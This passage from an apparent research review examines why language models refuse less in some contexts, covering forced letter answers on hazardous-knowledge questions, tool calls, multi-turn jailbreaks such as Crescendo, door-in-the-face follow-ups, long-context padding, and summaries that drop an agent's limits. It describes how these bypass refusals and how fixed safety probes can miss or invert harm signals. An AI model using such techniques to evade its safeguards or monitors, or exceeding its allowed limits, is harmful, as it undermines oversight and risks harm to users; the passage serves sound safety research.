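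The quality of the direction limits this conclusion. Removing it raised refusal in Qwen and Gemma, so it can't simply represent refusal there. Only Command R's direction passed a check that removing it leaves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts mostly intact. Command R is therefore the most informative case, but it started with only about 36 unsafe calls. The edit also changed only one layer, and refusal may depend on other layers or directions.

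When a call disappeared, the model had usually made no call at all. Of the calls the edited models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to have more effect on whether the model makes a call than on which call it makes.

### Separate groups of MLP units

Rodríguez and colleagues also asked whether the same MLP units write the harm signal in both settings. They studied four late layers. If unit $j$ has activity $a_j$ and adds its output vector $o_j$ to the residual stream in proportion to that activity, its contribution along a shared harm direction $r$ is $a_j\,(o_j \cdot r)$. Let $\Delta s_j$ be the average of this on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The researchers ranked the units by

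$$q_j = |\Delta s_j^{\text{tools}}| - |\Delta s_j^{\text{chat}}|.$$

The units at the top of the ranking formed the tool group and those at the bottom formed the chat group. Because $o_j \cdot r$ is the same in both settings, differences between the groups come from how active the units are.

The researchers then ablated each group by setting its activity to its average on harmless requests, and measured how far the harm projection fell at the final layer. They used separate requests to choose and to test the groups. In all seven dense models, with groups of 800 units or more, ablating the tool group lowered the tool projection more than ablating the chat group did, and the reverse held for the chat projection. Ablating either group also had more effect than ablating the matched random group described earlier.

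Some of this follows from the way the groups were chosen. Any ranking has a top and a bottom, and a unit that writes more of the harm signal with tools should matter more to that signal with tools. The correlations between complete rankings are better evidence that chat and tools differ. Within one setting, the units' contributions correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 between separate sets of requests in the dense models, but the correlation between chat and tools was only 0.11 to 0.45.

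The same test on attention heads gave inconsistent results. In 8 of 28 comparisons, ablating the other setting's heads had the larger effect. The unit result also did not hold in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. The experiment measured the harm projection, not refusal, so it doesn't show that separate units cause the model to refuse in the two settings.

### When the answer must be a letter

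Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied a different kind of output in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. To make an open-ended version, they removed the four options and reworded questions that depended on them.

About 10% of Llama's responses to the open questions were refusals, compared with about 1% of Qwen's. When given options and told to answer with only a letter, both models almost always did so, even for questions they usually refused in the open version. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice version had no significant relation to how often they refused the open one. The scoring also differed here, since the researchers searched open answers for refusal phrases but looked only at the most probable first token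 for multiple-choice answers. This is a smaller problem than with tools, because a single letter can hardly contain a refusal.

The instruction to reply with a letter, rather than the answer options themselves, was the main cause of the drop in refusals. The test used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. With the options but no instruction about the format, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal was still about 0.5. Telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to reply with a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Results were similar across three wordings, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

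The first token is a good measure of refusal here. In Llama's open answers, "I" began 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other responses.

#### The refusal direction

Epifantsev and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from a separate dataset and measured its cosine similarity with the hidden states at layer 11 of Llama. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity averaged 0.11 to 0.12 when the questions were open-ended and about 0.035 when they were multiple-choice. It averaged about 0.03 for harmless reference prompts and about 0.34 for clearly harmful ones.

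The researchers describe the multiple-choice states as about three times closer to the harmless end of the scale. More exactly, the cosine similarity is about a third as large. If the harmless reference is 0% and the harmful reference is 100%, the open questions are at about 27% and the multiple-choice versions at about 2%. So even the open questions that Llama usually refuses are closer to the harmless reference.

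A cosine similarity can also fall because the rest of the hidden state grows while the projection stays the same. Reporting the projection too would rule this out. In Qwen, the difference had the same sign but was weak and based on few refused questions.

As a control, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the multiple-choice runs. This hardly changed the probabilities of the answer letters, so the direction doesn't seem to encode the answer. Removing it from the open runs made refusals less likely, as expected.

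#### The tuned lens

To see when each output appears, the researchers used a *tuned lens*. Like early decoding, it converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities, but it first applies a correction learned for that layer:

$$p^{l}(w) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_l\,x^{l} + b_l)\big)_w.$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, LN is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token $w$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

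In multiple-choice prompts, the correct letter's probability rose sharply at layers 15 to 18 in Llama and 22 to 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model refused the open version of the question. The refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer in these prompts. In open prompts, it rose gradually over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen.

Each format had its own lens, which weakens the comparison. The multiple-choice lens was trained on prompts whose final output is nearly always a letter, so it may convert a weak refusal signal into letter probabilities or lose it. Applying the open-question lens to multiple-choice prompts would be a useful check.

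#### Removing the letter heads

Finally, Epifantsev and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output raises the scores of the four letters. They removed the top ten in Llama and tested the model on questions they had not used to find the heads. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65, and the refusal token's probability rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. The results were similar whether they set the heads to zero or to their average on open questions. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little.

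This is the main causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but refusal returned only slightly. In the multiple-choice prompts without a letter instruction, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5. Refusal did not return in Qwen. The researchers also list a limitation, which is that the letter persisted despite ablation when the system prompt required one.

The refusal token's probability may have increased because the letters' scores fell, not because the model computed any more of a refusal. Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the letters' scores raises the probability of every other token. Suppose the four letters together start at 0.98 (an assumed figure), with the correct one at 0.77 and the refusal token at 0.0075. Lowering all four scores by about 2.1 divides the letters' weight by 8 relative to everything else. The correct letter falls to about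 0.68 and the refusal token rises to about 0.05, close to the observed values, without any change in the refusal token's own score.

The random heads can't rule this out, because they contribute less to the letters. A better control is to compare the refusal token, "I", with "The" and "To", the most common first words of Llama's open answers. If removing the letter heads specifically increases refusal, "I" should rise faster than those words.

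### A higher threshold or a competing output

The two explanations are closer than they appear. Suppose a request has a harm projection $h$, the score for refusing is $ah + b$ with $a > 0$, and the best alternative output has a score of $z$. The model refuses when

$$ah + b > z, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad h > \frac{z - b}{a}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. With invented values of $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, an ordinary answer with a score of 2 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a tool call with a score of 6 gives 2.5. The model would then refuse a request with $h = 1.5$ in chat but carry it out with tools. A stronger competing output can therefore raise the threshold without any change in how the model represents harm.

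*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers some support for this in the case of tools. It describes a tendency to call tools that comes from the tool set-up itself, though the meaning of a request can suppress it. The paper did not study refusal, but such a tendency would act like a higher $z$.

Context can also lower $h$. If tools reduced it from 3 to 2 in the example, the model would make the call, and restoring the old value would bring back the refusal. For a request that fell from 1.5 to 0.5, restoring the old value would change nothing, because 1.5 is still below the tool threshold. A mixture of both kinds of request would produce a partial recovery like the one Gupta and colleagues found.

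In the multiple-choice experiments, the instruction to answer with a letter must weaken the refusal signal before the letter itself appears. The similarity to the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, before the letter's probability rose at layers 15 to 18. The heads that the researchers removed are later still, at about layers 24 to 31. The researchers also measured the similarity five tokens from the end of Llama's prompt but read the letter at the last token, which cannot affect earlier positions. The letter may still add to the effect by competing with a refusal at the output.

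The instruction always came before the question, so it could have altered the question's hidden states. If it worked equally well when placed after the question, changes to those states could not be the cause.

A tool call also competes less directly with a refusal than an answer letter does, because a model can write a refusal and make a call in the same response. Nawal and colleagues found that the connection between refusals and tool calls varies widely by model. They estimated a refusal direction from text answers and steered along it where the model decides whether to call the tool. Compared with random steering of the same strength, this reduced harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 33.3 in Hermes-3-8B, but increased them by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B.

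They also trained the models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by 19.6 to 61.5 points, while the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Some of what controls text refusal in those models therefore also controls tool use. In the other four, the training also reduced or disrupted tool use on harmless requests, so any drop in harmful calls may have little to do with refusal.

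## Conversations of several turns

Most of the contexts discussed so far were written before the model produced anything. In a conversation, the context also includes the model's own earlier answers, and a user can spread a single aim over several messages. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a simulated user pursued harmful objectives with three assistants, either in one message or over several turns. The responses were much more harmful over several turns.

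Two studies of hidden states seem to support opposite answers to whether the assistants still represented the request as harmful when they answered it.

### One response, several histories

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from innocent-looking questions to harmful content. They tested Llama-3-8B and a version with "circuit breakers", extra training that pushes the hidden states for harmful text away from their usual directions, disrupting the output. In earlier tests, this training had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary model.

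For the internal measurements, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand and saved the final harmful response from each. They fed each response back into both models, first with only the last user message before it, then with one earlier exchange added, and so on up to the full conversation. The response stayed the same, so any change in its hidden states had to come from the earlier turns.

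A small neural network, trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges, then used the hidden state of each token in the response to label that token harmful or harmless. The share of tokens labelled harmful tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the conversation, usually with a sharp drop at the first restored exchange. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the share rose considerably.

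Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model keeps complying because no single prompt in these conversations has an explicitly harmful context, which keeps the hidden states in a region typical of harmless text.

The sharp drop at the first restored exchange may have a simpler cause. The last message in such a conversation can refer to earlier ones and make little sense alone. A long, detailed response is an odd way to continue from that message alone, so the response's hidden states may be unusual for reasons unrelated to harm. In the two conversations that the researchers describe most closely, the states recorded with only the last message did form a separate cluster.

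The comparison also includes no harmless conversations, so it can't show whether a longer history makes this classifier rate *any* response as less harmful. The classifier was over 99% accurate on held-out tokens for both models, but the researchers apparently split their data by token rather than by response. Tokens from the same response could appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate the accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting some difference other than harm between its training data and the Crescendo conversations.

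They also merged the whole conversation into a single user message. The results were nearly identical, so the template markers that show who wrote each message seem to matter little. When they prevented the final response from attending to the model's earlier answers, the harmful share rose in some conversations and changed much less in others. Because this is an intervention, it shows that earlier answers can affect how the model represents a later one, but not whether they affect refusal, since the researchers supplied the final response themselves.

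### The last token of the user's message

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, measured hidden states before the response begins. They used the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness encoded for single requests. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three automated attack methods, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, in conversations of up to ten turns. For each turn, they built four versions of the input:

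| History | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole conversation up to that turn |
| Absent | Only the current user message |
| Neutral | Harmless filler turns, then the harmful goal stated directly |
| Compressed | The whole conversation merged into one user message |

Each harmfulness direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless cases. The cases were requests alone, the same requests after filler turns, or the final turns of complete conversations. The training data were 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals matched by topic, and the test data were 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another dataset. A direction's score is how often it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one.

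The directions separated the two groups better in middle and late turns than in early ones. Separation increased most for the direction from complete conversations, and the trend was clearest for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Separation was best with the full history and generally worse when the history was removed or compressed. The abstract places this effect at the end-of-turn marker, but according to the methods section, the harmfulness directions all come from the last token before that marker.

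Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their measurements are compatible with this but don't establish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless conversations score 0 along the harmfulness direction, successful attacks 3 and failed attacks 6. The direction would separate harmful from harmless conversations perfectly, even though successful attacks scored only half as high as failed ones. Comparing the scores of successful and failed attacks at the same turn would test the claim more directly.

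The test goals also made separation easier. The harmless ones were mostly everyday questions about subjects such as history, bicycle repair and celebrities, while many of the harmful ones concerned crime, hatred or violence. A direction could therefore score well partly by separating the goals by subject. Only the training goals were matched by topic to prevent this.

The researchers defined the refusal direction as the difference in hidden states between successful and failed attacks at the end-of-turn marker, the first template token after the user's message. This direction had only a weak cosine similarity with the harmfulness directions and separated its two groups less reliably. They note that it isn't a direct measure of refusal. A judge scored each final response for harmful content, so a vague or useless answer could count as a failed attack, as a refusal would.

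The study makes no causal test. Husieva and Alvarez neither steered nor patched the models, and they describe their analyses as correlational.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies recorded hidden states at different tokens. The model could represent the user's last message as harmful and still represent its own response as ordinary text. Role-play framing produces a similar difference between the hidden states at the request and at the decision position. Response tokens come after the decision position, when the model has in effect already started to comply, so their hidden states may not help much to explain why it complied.

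The classifiers also came from different data. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs only on single-turn exchanges, whereas the best direction in the 2026 study came from complete conversations. In that study, directions from single requests and from requests after filler varied more across layers and were less reliable in early ones. This supports the idea that single-turn training explains part of the conflict. But conversations also differ by attack method. Directions from one method generally worked less well on the others, and the X-Teaming directions were nearly perpendicular to those from the other two.

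The two studies also used different measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, while Husieva and Alvarez ranked harmful cases against harmless ones, which requires no boundary. If a long history shifts every conversation towards the harmless side, the count falls but the ranking doesn't change.

For example, suppose a probe reads the first of two numbers in a hidden state and labels the state harmful if that number is above 2:

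| Condition | Harmful average | Harmless average | Probe's label for the harmful average | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | Harmful | 4 |
| Long conversation | (1.5, 3) | (−2.5, 0) | Harmless | 5 |

In the long conversation, the fixed probe misses the harmful case. But the two groups are further apart than before, so a newly fitted direction could separate them more easily. Both published results could therefore come from the same hidden states. The 2025 study couldn't detect a shared shift like this because it included no harmless conversations.

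Husieva and Alvarez suggest that their result could also arise because attackers state their aims more openly in later turns. Explicit messages would be easier to recognise as harmful even if the model had accumulated nothing from the history. This can't explain the fall in the 2025 study, where the response stayed the same. It also can't fully explain the 2026 result, because removing the history generally made separation worse even though the last message was the same.

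Still, the missing history contained explicit text of its own, and without it the last message may be ambiguous. The neutral condition doesn't isolate the effect of the history either, because it also replaces the attack's last message with the goal stated directly. A better control would keep the final message fixed and replace the history with harmless turns on the same topic, after which the message still makes sense.

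The studies' results also differ on merging turns. Merging left Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements nearly unchanged but generally lowered separation in the later study. The turn markers may matter more at the end of the user's message than inside a long response. A direction computed from conversations in the usual format may also work less well on merged text simply because the format differs. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 2025 study used only five conversations, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

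One experiment could resolve most of this conflict by recording hidden states at both the user's last token and the response in the same conversations, applying classifiers trained on single-turn and multi-turn conversations at each position, and including harmless conversations with the same number of turns. For now, the conflict looks more like a difference in measurement than a contradiction about what the models represent.

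### Directions that reverse

In the example above, the harmful cases still had the higher value along the old direction. In real conversations, even that order can change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly for factual accuracy in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. A simple classifier then learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the correct and incorrect answers, the overall margin is

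$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the order has reversed.

In the simplest test, the user announced an "opposite day" in a short conversation and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Within three exchanges, the margin became negative even for basic science questions. A direction for ethical judgements reversed in the same way. The classifier might have learned to identify the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included. It then had to find a direction that kept its meaning in those conversations too.

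That direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and on questions about consciousness from 86.4% to 36.4%. Even on basic questions about the model's identity, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakra conversation.

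Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and several of their tests fit this view. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the margin moved back and forth as the model switched sides. Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma produced itself. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less, perhaps because the model was clearly writing fiction. After the model had made claims about chakras, adding an exchange in which it criticised them partly reversed the change.

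The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3-14B reversed on opposite day, but its answers to the other questions were too unreliable for the researchers to test it on the longer conversations.

The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers estimated a separate direction just before the answer and pushed the hidden states along it. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". The same push made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation, but kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore not work in another.

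### What this means for a fixed probe

None of these tests concerned refusal or harmfulness, and the ethics direction was tested only on opposite day. It is still unclear whether a harmfulness direction reverses in ordinary conversations, but a safety probe with fixed weights also depends on a direction keeping its meaning.

If a conversation shifts all the probe's scores by the same amount, moving the threshold would correct the error. If the direction that represents harmfulness changes, the probe needs retraining. A reversal of that direction is the most dangerous case, because the probe would give the lowest harmfulness scores to the most harmful content, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help.

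Ordinary checks could miss such a reversal. Suppose a developer tests the probe in the middle of a long conversation by inserting familiar harmful and harmless requests on unrelated subjects. If harmfulness behaves like factuality, the probe will classify these requests correctly even though it misclassifies requests on the subject of the conversation. Detecting the reversal requires test requests on that subject.

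*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must consider the dialogue history, because scoring a single prompt can't capture an intention spread over several turns. But access to the history is not enough. In the full-history runs by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the hidden states could draw on the entire conversation through attention, yet the classifier tended to find less harm as the history grew. A probe for conversations also needs training examples of harmful and harmless conversations, preferably matched in topic and number of turns.

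### Requests that follow a refusal

In another kind of conversation, the model has already refused a request. After a refusal, users often ask for something smaller. Psychologists call this sequence the door-in-the-face technique, and it can make people more likely to agree to the smaller request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine commercial models.

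The main experiment used 60 small requests, each for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Each had a larger version that asked the model to rank every member of the class, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan tested each small request in four conditions: alone, after a harmless question on the same topic, after a larger request on an unrelated topic, and after its own larger version. Each model received each request ten times per condition. Two judge models from other companies labelled the replies, and Jordan counted a reply as an answer only if both agreed.

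| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the related large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
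| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison. Its rates for the direct and related conditions were within 2.1 points of those in the table.

The related large request raised the answer rate in four Claude models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in the other two models could be due to chance. Jordan chose the requests because Opus 5 had refused them at least once. This could have created a false gain, but the direct condition guards against it by using new replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro also started from a similar rate to Opus 5, but its rate fell while Opus 5's rose.

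The models seem to differ mainly in how they respond to an earlier refusal of any kind. In the controls, an unrelated refusal raised the answer rate in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, made no clear difference in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered it in the other five. Yet every model answered more often after the related request than after the unrelated one, although the difference was too small to be reliable in GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Haiku 4.5, for example, an earlier refusal of any kind lowered the answer rate by more than retreating from a related request raised it.

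The harmless question lowered the answer rate in all nine models, so part of the drop may come from having any earlier turn. The study didn't include a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would have helped separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject. The results also don't explain why models from different companies respond differently. Model size doesn't account for the difference, and the researchers had no access to how the companies trained their models.

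Both judges labelled Opus 5's first reply to the large request a full refusal in only 57.5% of runs, and some of the other replies already contained much of the ranking. Opus 5 answered the small request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal, compared with at least 97% after other replies. Some of its overall gain may therefore come from continuing an answer it had already begun. But the requests that led to full refusals were also harder. When Jordan compared each request with its own direct rate and weighted by the number of full refusals, the gain was still 27.0 points.

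#### Judgements and usable content

The effect did not extend to requests from public test sets that the models had refused. Across 399 combinations of model and request, no model's rate rose significantly. Opus 5's rate fell by 13.3 points, but with 30 requests this could easily be chance. Most of the refused test requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 main requests asked only for an opinion.

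In a separate comparison across six models, the earlier refusal raised the answer rate by 20.5 points on requests for judgements or explanations and lowered it by 11.7 points on requests for usable content. Each request ran only once per condition, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for explanations of the same topic, and the models consistently answered 263 of them. This shows that the type of content requested strongly affects refusal, but the requests were single-turn, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of an earlier refusal. The experiment also had no control that reworded the requests while still asking for usable content.

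One explanation is that the model stays consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. In the main experiment, Opus 5 mostly refused because it lacked grounds for a judgement. It can give a single opinion, labelled as one, without those grounds. But when it has refused to provide a set of instructions, a smaller piece of them is still part of what it refused. This explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of request, but Jordan had planned to compare reasons for refusing within the main experiment and couldn't, because the model gave the same kind of reason for nearly all its refusals.

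#### Refusals that the model did not write

A commercial service may block a request with a separate classifier before or while the model replies. In the initial screening of 7,664 test prompts, such a classifier stopped Opus 5 on 794 and the model itself refused 790, so a single refusal rate would have combined the two systems in nearly equal parts.

An appendix to the paper says the analyses excluded these blocks, but the ethics section says they counted as failures to answer. The inconsistency probably matters little for the 60 main requests, where almost no labels were missing. Jordan assumes that only refusals written by the model can respond to the conversation, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation could respond to it too.

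#### What an internal test would compare

The experiment measured only behaviour. To find the cause inside a model, a researcher would need an open-weight model whose answers change in a similar way. The researcher would put the same small request after each kind of first turn, including a harmless question on an unrelated topic, then measure harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the decision position. The directions used for these measurements should come from other two-turn conversations, since a direction found in single-turn prompts might not represent the same thing in two-turn ones.

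If an earlier refusal makes the small request look more harmful to the model, the harmfulness projection should rise at the request. If the model is continuing its earlier refusal, the change may appear only at the decision position, where attention heads could copy information directly from the refusal's tokens. Blocking attention from the request to those tokens would test the first explanation, and blocking attention from the decision position to them would test the second.

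The researcher could also keep both user messages fixed and replace the refusal with a neutral reply of the same length. This would separate the effect of the refusal from that of the large request. Running these comparisons on requests for opinions and on requests for usable content would show whether the model's hidden states already differ between the two kinds at the request, or only when the model begins its answer.

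## Long and compressed contexts

A long conversation, a pasted book or a run of tool outputs can surround a request with tens of thousands of tokens. If a model then refuses less often, there are at least three possible explanations. The request may receive less attention because the added tokens take some of it. The model may fail to combine information scattered through the text. Or software may have removed some of the information by shortening or compressing the input before the model answered.

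There is little evidence from inside the model for any of these three explanations. For lost information, one study measured a refusal direction in models reading compressed requests. For diluted attention, there is one measurement of attention weights. For failed combination, the only evidence comes from the model's behaviour.

Longer contexts can raise refusal rates as well as lower them. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm's tasks. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its starting level according to the results section. With that much padding, Grok also scored zero on harmless tasks, so it had not become more capable of doing harm.

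Long inputs can reduce a model's performance even when it retrieves all the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding, and a similar drop when the evidence came directly before the question. A fall in refusals on long inputs may therefore be part of a more general decline in performance.

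### Repeating the request

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept images as well as text. The models received harmful requests with and without tools for tagging images, zooming, reading text in images and running code. Across three test sets, the average rate of failing to refuse rose from 32.3% without tools to 38.0% with them. It rose in every model, by 2.3 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and by 12.6 in GLM-5V-Turbo.

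Takehi and colleagues attribute part of the increase to context dilution, meaning that the request's harmful intent becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when the model called no tool and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls. But the models chose how many calls to make. A model can refuse before calling any tool if it detects the harm at once, and it keeps working if it classifies the request as ordinary. The number of calls may therefore partly reflect how the model had already judged the request.

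Repeating the request gives better evidence because it is an intervention. After a model that had used tools gave its final answer, the researchers discarded that answer and repeated the original question and image in a new user message that didn't mention safety. The model then answered again without tools. Failures fell by 7.6% on average. This is probably a relative figure, since the researchers call the repair partial and tool use had added only 5.7 points to the failure rate. If so, repetition removed about 2.9 points, or half of the increase.

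The original request stayed in the context throughout, so the models still had access to it. Because of the causal mask, the accumulating tool outputs could affect only later positions, which is consistent with dilution. However, the researchers did not measure attention, and the repeated request was also the most recent text, which models may favour regardless of how much comes before it. Keeping the request last while varying the amount of text before it would show whether length has a separate effect.

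Repeating the request also gave the model a second attempt and a new user turn, and the study doesn't describe a control in which the new message left out the request. The second copy could also attend to the text between the two copies, as the repeated answer options could in Ok and Lee's experiment.

In another test, the only tool was a zoom that either worked normally or returned the whole original image. The failure rates were almost the same, at 34.0% and 34.2%, so the content of the tool's output seems to matter little. Since showing the model the full image again did not reduce failures, the benefit of repetition probably came from the question or the new turn, not from the image.

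Takehi and colleagues also suggest that describing the tools' results displaces safety considerations. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of refusals with tools began by describing the image, compared with 18.6% without. A similar competition between outputs has been proposed for answer letters and tool calls. Repeating the question could reduce that competition by prompting a direct reply, even if attention to the original request had never changed.

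*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured attention and found that as the model's own reasoning grew longer, a harmful request received less attention relative to a harmless part of the same prompt. Extra tokens alone would reduce both attention weights in the same proportion, so the shift was more selective than simple dilution. The measurement is correlational, though, and doesn't show what the attention heads copied.

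### Inferring an unstated aim

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoid helping with a harmful aim that they must infer from the context. Each of its 100 harmful requests had one version that stated the aim and three that left it unstated. Each version appeared with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from books, for a total of 1,200 examples. The 15 models tested included some without special training for reasoning.

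A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 on how fully it achieved the harmful aim. The safety ratio is the share of responses that scored below 5. This differs from a refusal rate because vague, mistaken or partly harmful answers also count as safe.

| Model | Aim stated: 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 | Aim inferred: 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% / 96% / 95% | 55% / 43% / 42% |
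| GPT-oss-120b | 100% / 99% / 98% | 91% / 58% / 40% |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 100% / 100% / 100% | 44% / 64% / 60% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 100% / 72% / 55% | 27% / 5% / 6% |

Most of the average gap between stated and inferred aims exists without any added text. Added text lowers the ratio by another 13 points for inferred aims and 5 for stated ones, with little change after 16,000 tokens. The effect differs widely between models. Qwen3-next became safer with added text, though this could mean more refusals or worse answers. In Gemini-3-flash, added text greatly weakened the response even to stated aims, so a failure to infer the aim can't be the only problem.

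The low ratios probably don't result from models failing to combine the information. A model that couldn't combine it would rarely achieve the harmful aim, so its responses would count as safe. Fu and colleagues also tested whether three models could infer harmless aims in the same way, and the models succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. Because these aims differed from the harmful ones, this doesn't prove that the models inferred each harmful aim, but it makes a general inability to infer aims this way unlikely.

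A model can still combine the information without recognising that the result is harmful. Fu and colleagues looked for this in the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b, using the inferred aims with 16,000 added tokens. At the lowest reasoning setting, 72.7% of responses were unsafe with no sign that the model had recognised the harm, 20.3% included a warning but still complied, and 7% were safe. At the highest setting, the corresponding figures were 13.0%, 10.0% and 76%. The model therefore fails in both ways, but more often by not recognising the harm. But written reasoning can omit what a model represents internally, and nobody measured harmfulness in the hidden states.

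Spreading the relevant information through the text, instead of keeping it together, lowered GPT-oss-120b's average safety ratio from 86.1% to 68.0%, but GPT-oss-20b's only from 73.8% to 72.3%. Since a model must combine the information to give an unsafe response, scattering it probably makes the harm harder to recognise rather than making the information harder to combine.

A system prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information raised the ratio from 68% to 97% in GPT-oss-20b and from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1. In GPT-oss-20b's worst case, with 64,000 added tokens, the ratio rose from 40% to 95%. This is evidence against a strong version of dilution, because the instruction still worked even though it came before all the added text. The system prompt also raised refusals of sensitive but harmless requests from 4.7% to 11.7% in GPT-oss-20b, but not in GPT-4.1.

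### Deleted text

Software that runs agents often replaces a long history with a summary (compaction). In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never lost control when they had the full context or a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do. When the summary omitted those limits, they lost control in 87% of runs, so the omission caused the failures in this test, rather than the shorter context. *Governance Decay* (2026) also distinguishes deleting a constraint from weaker attention to one that is still present.

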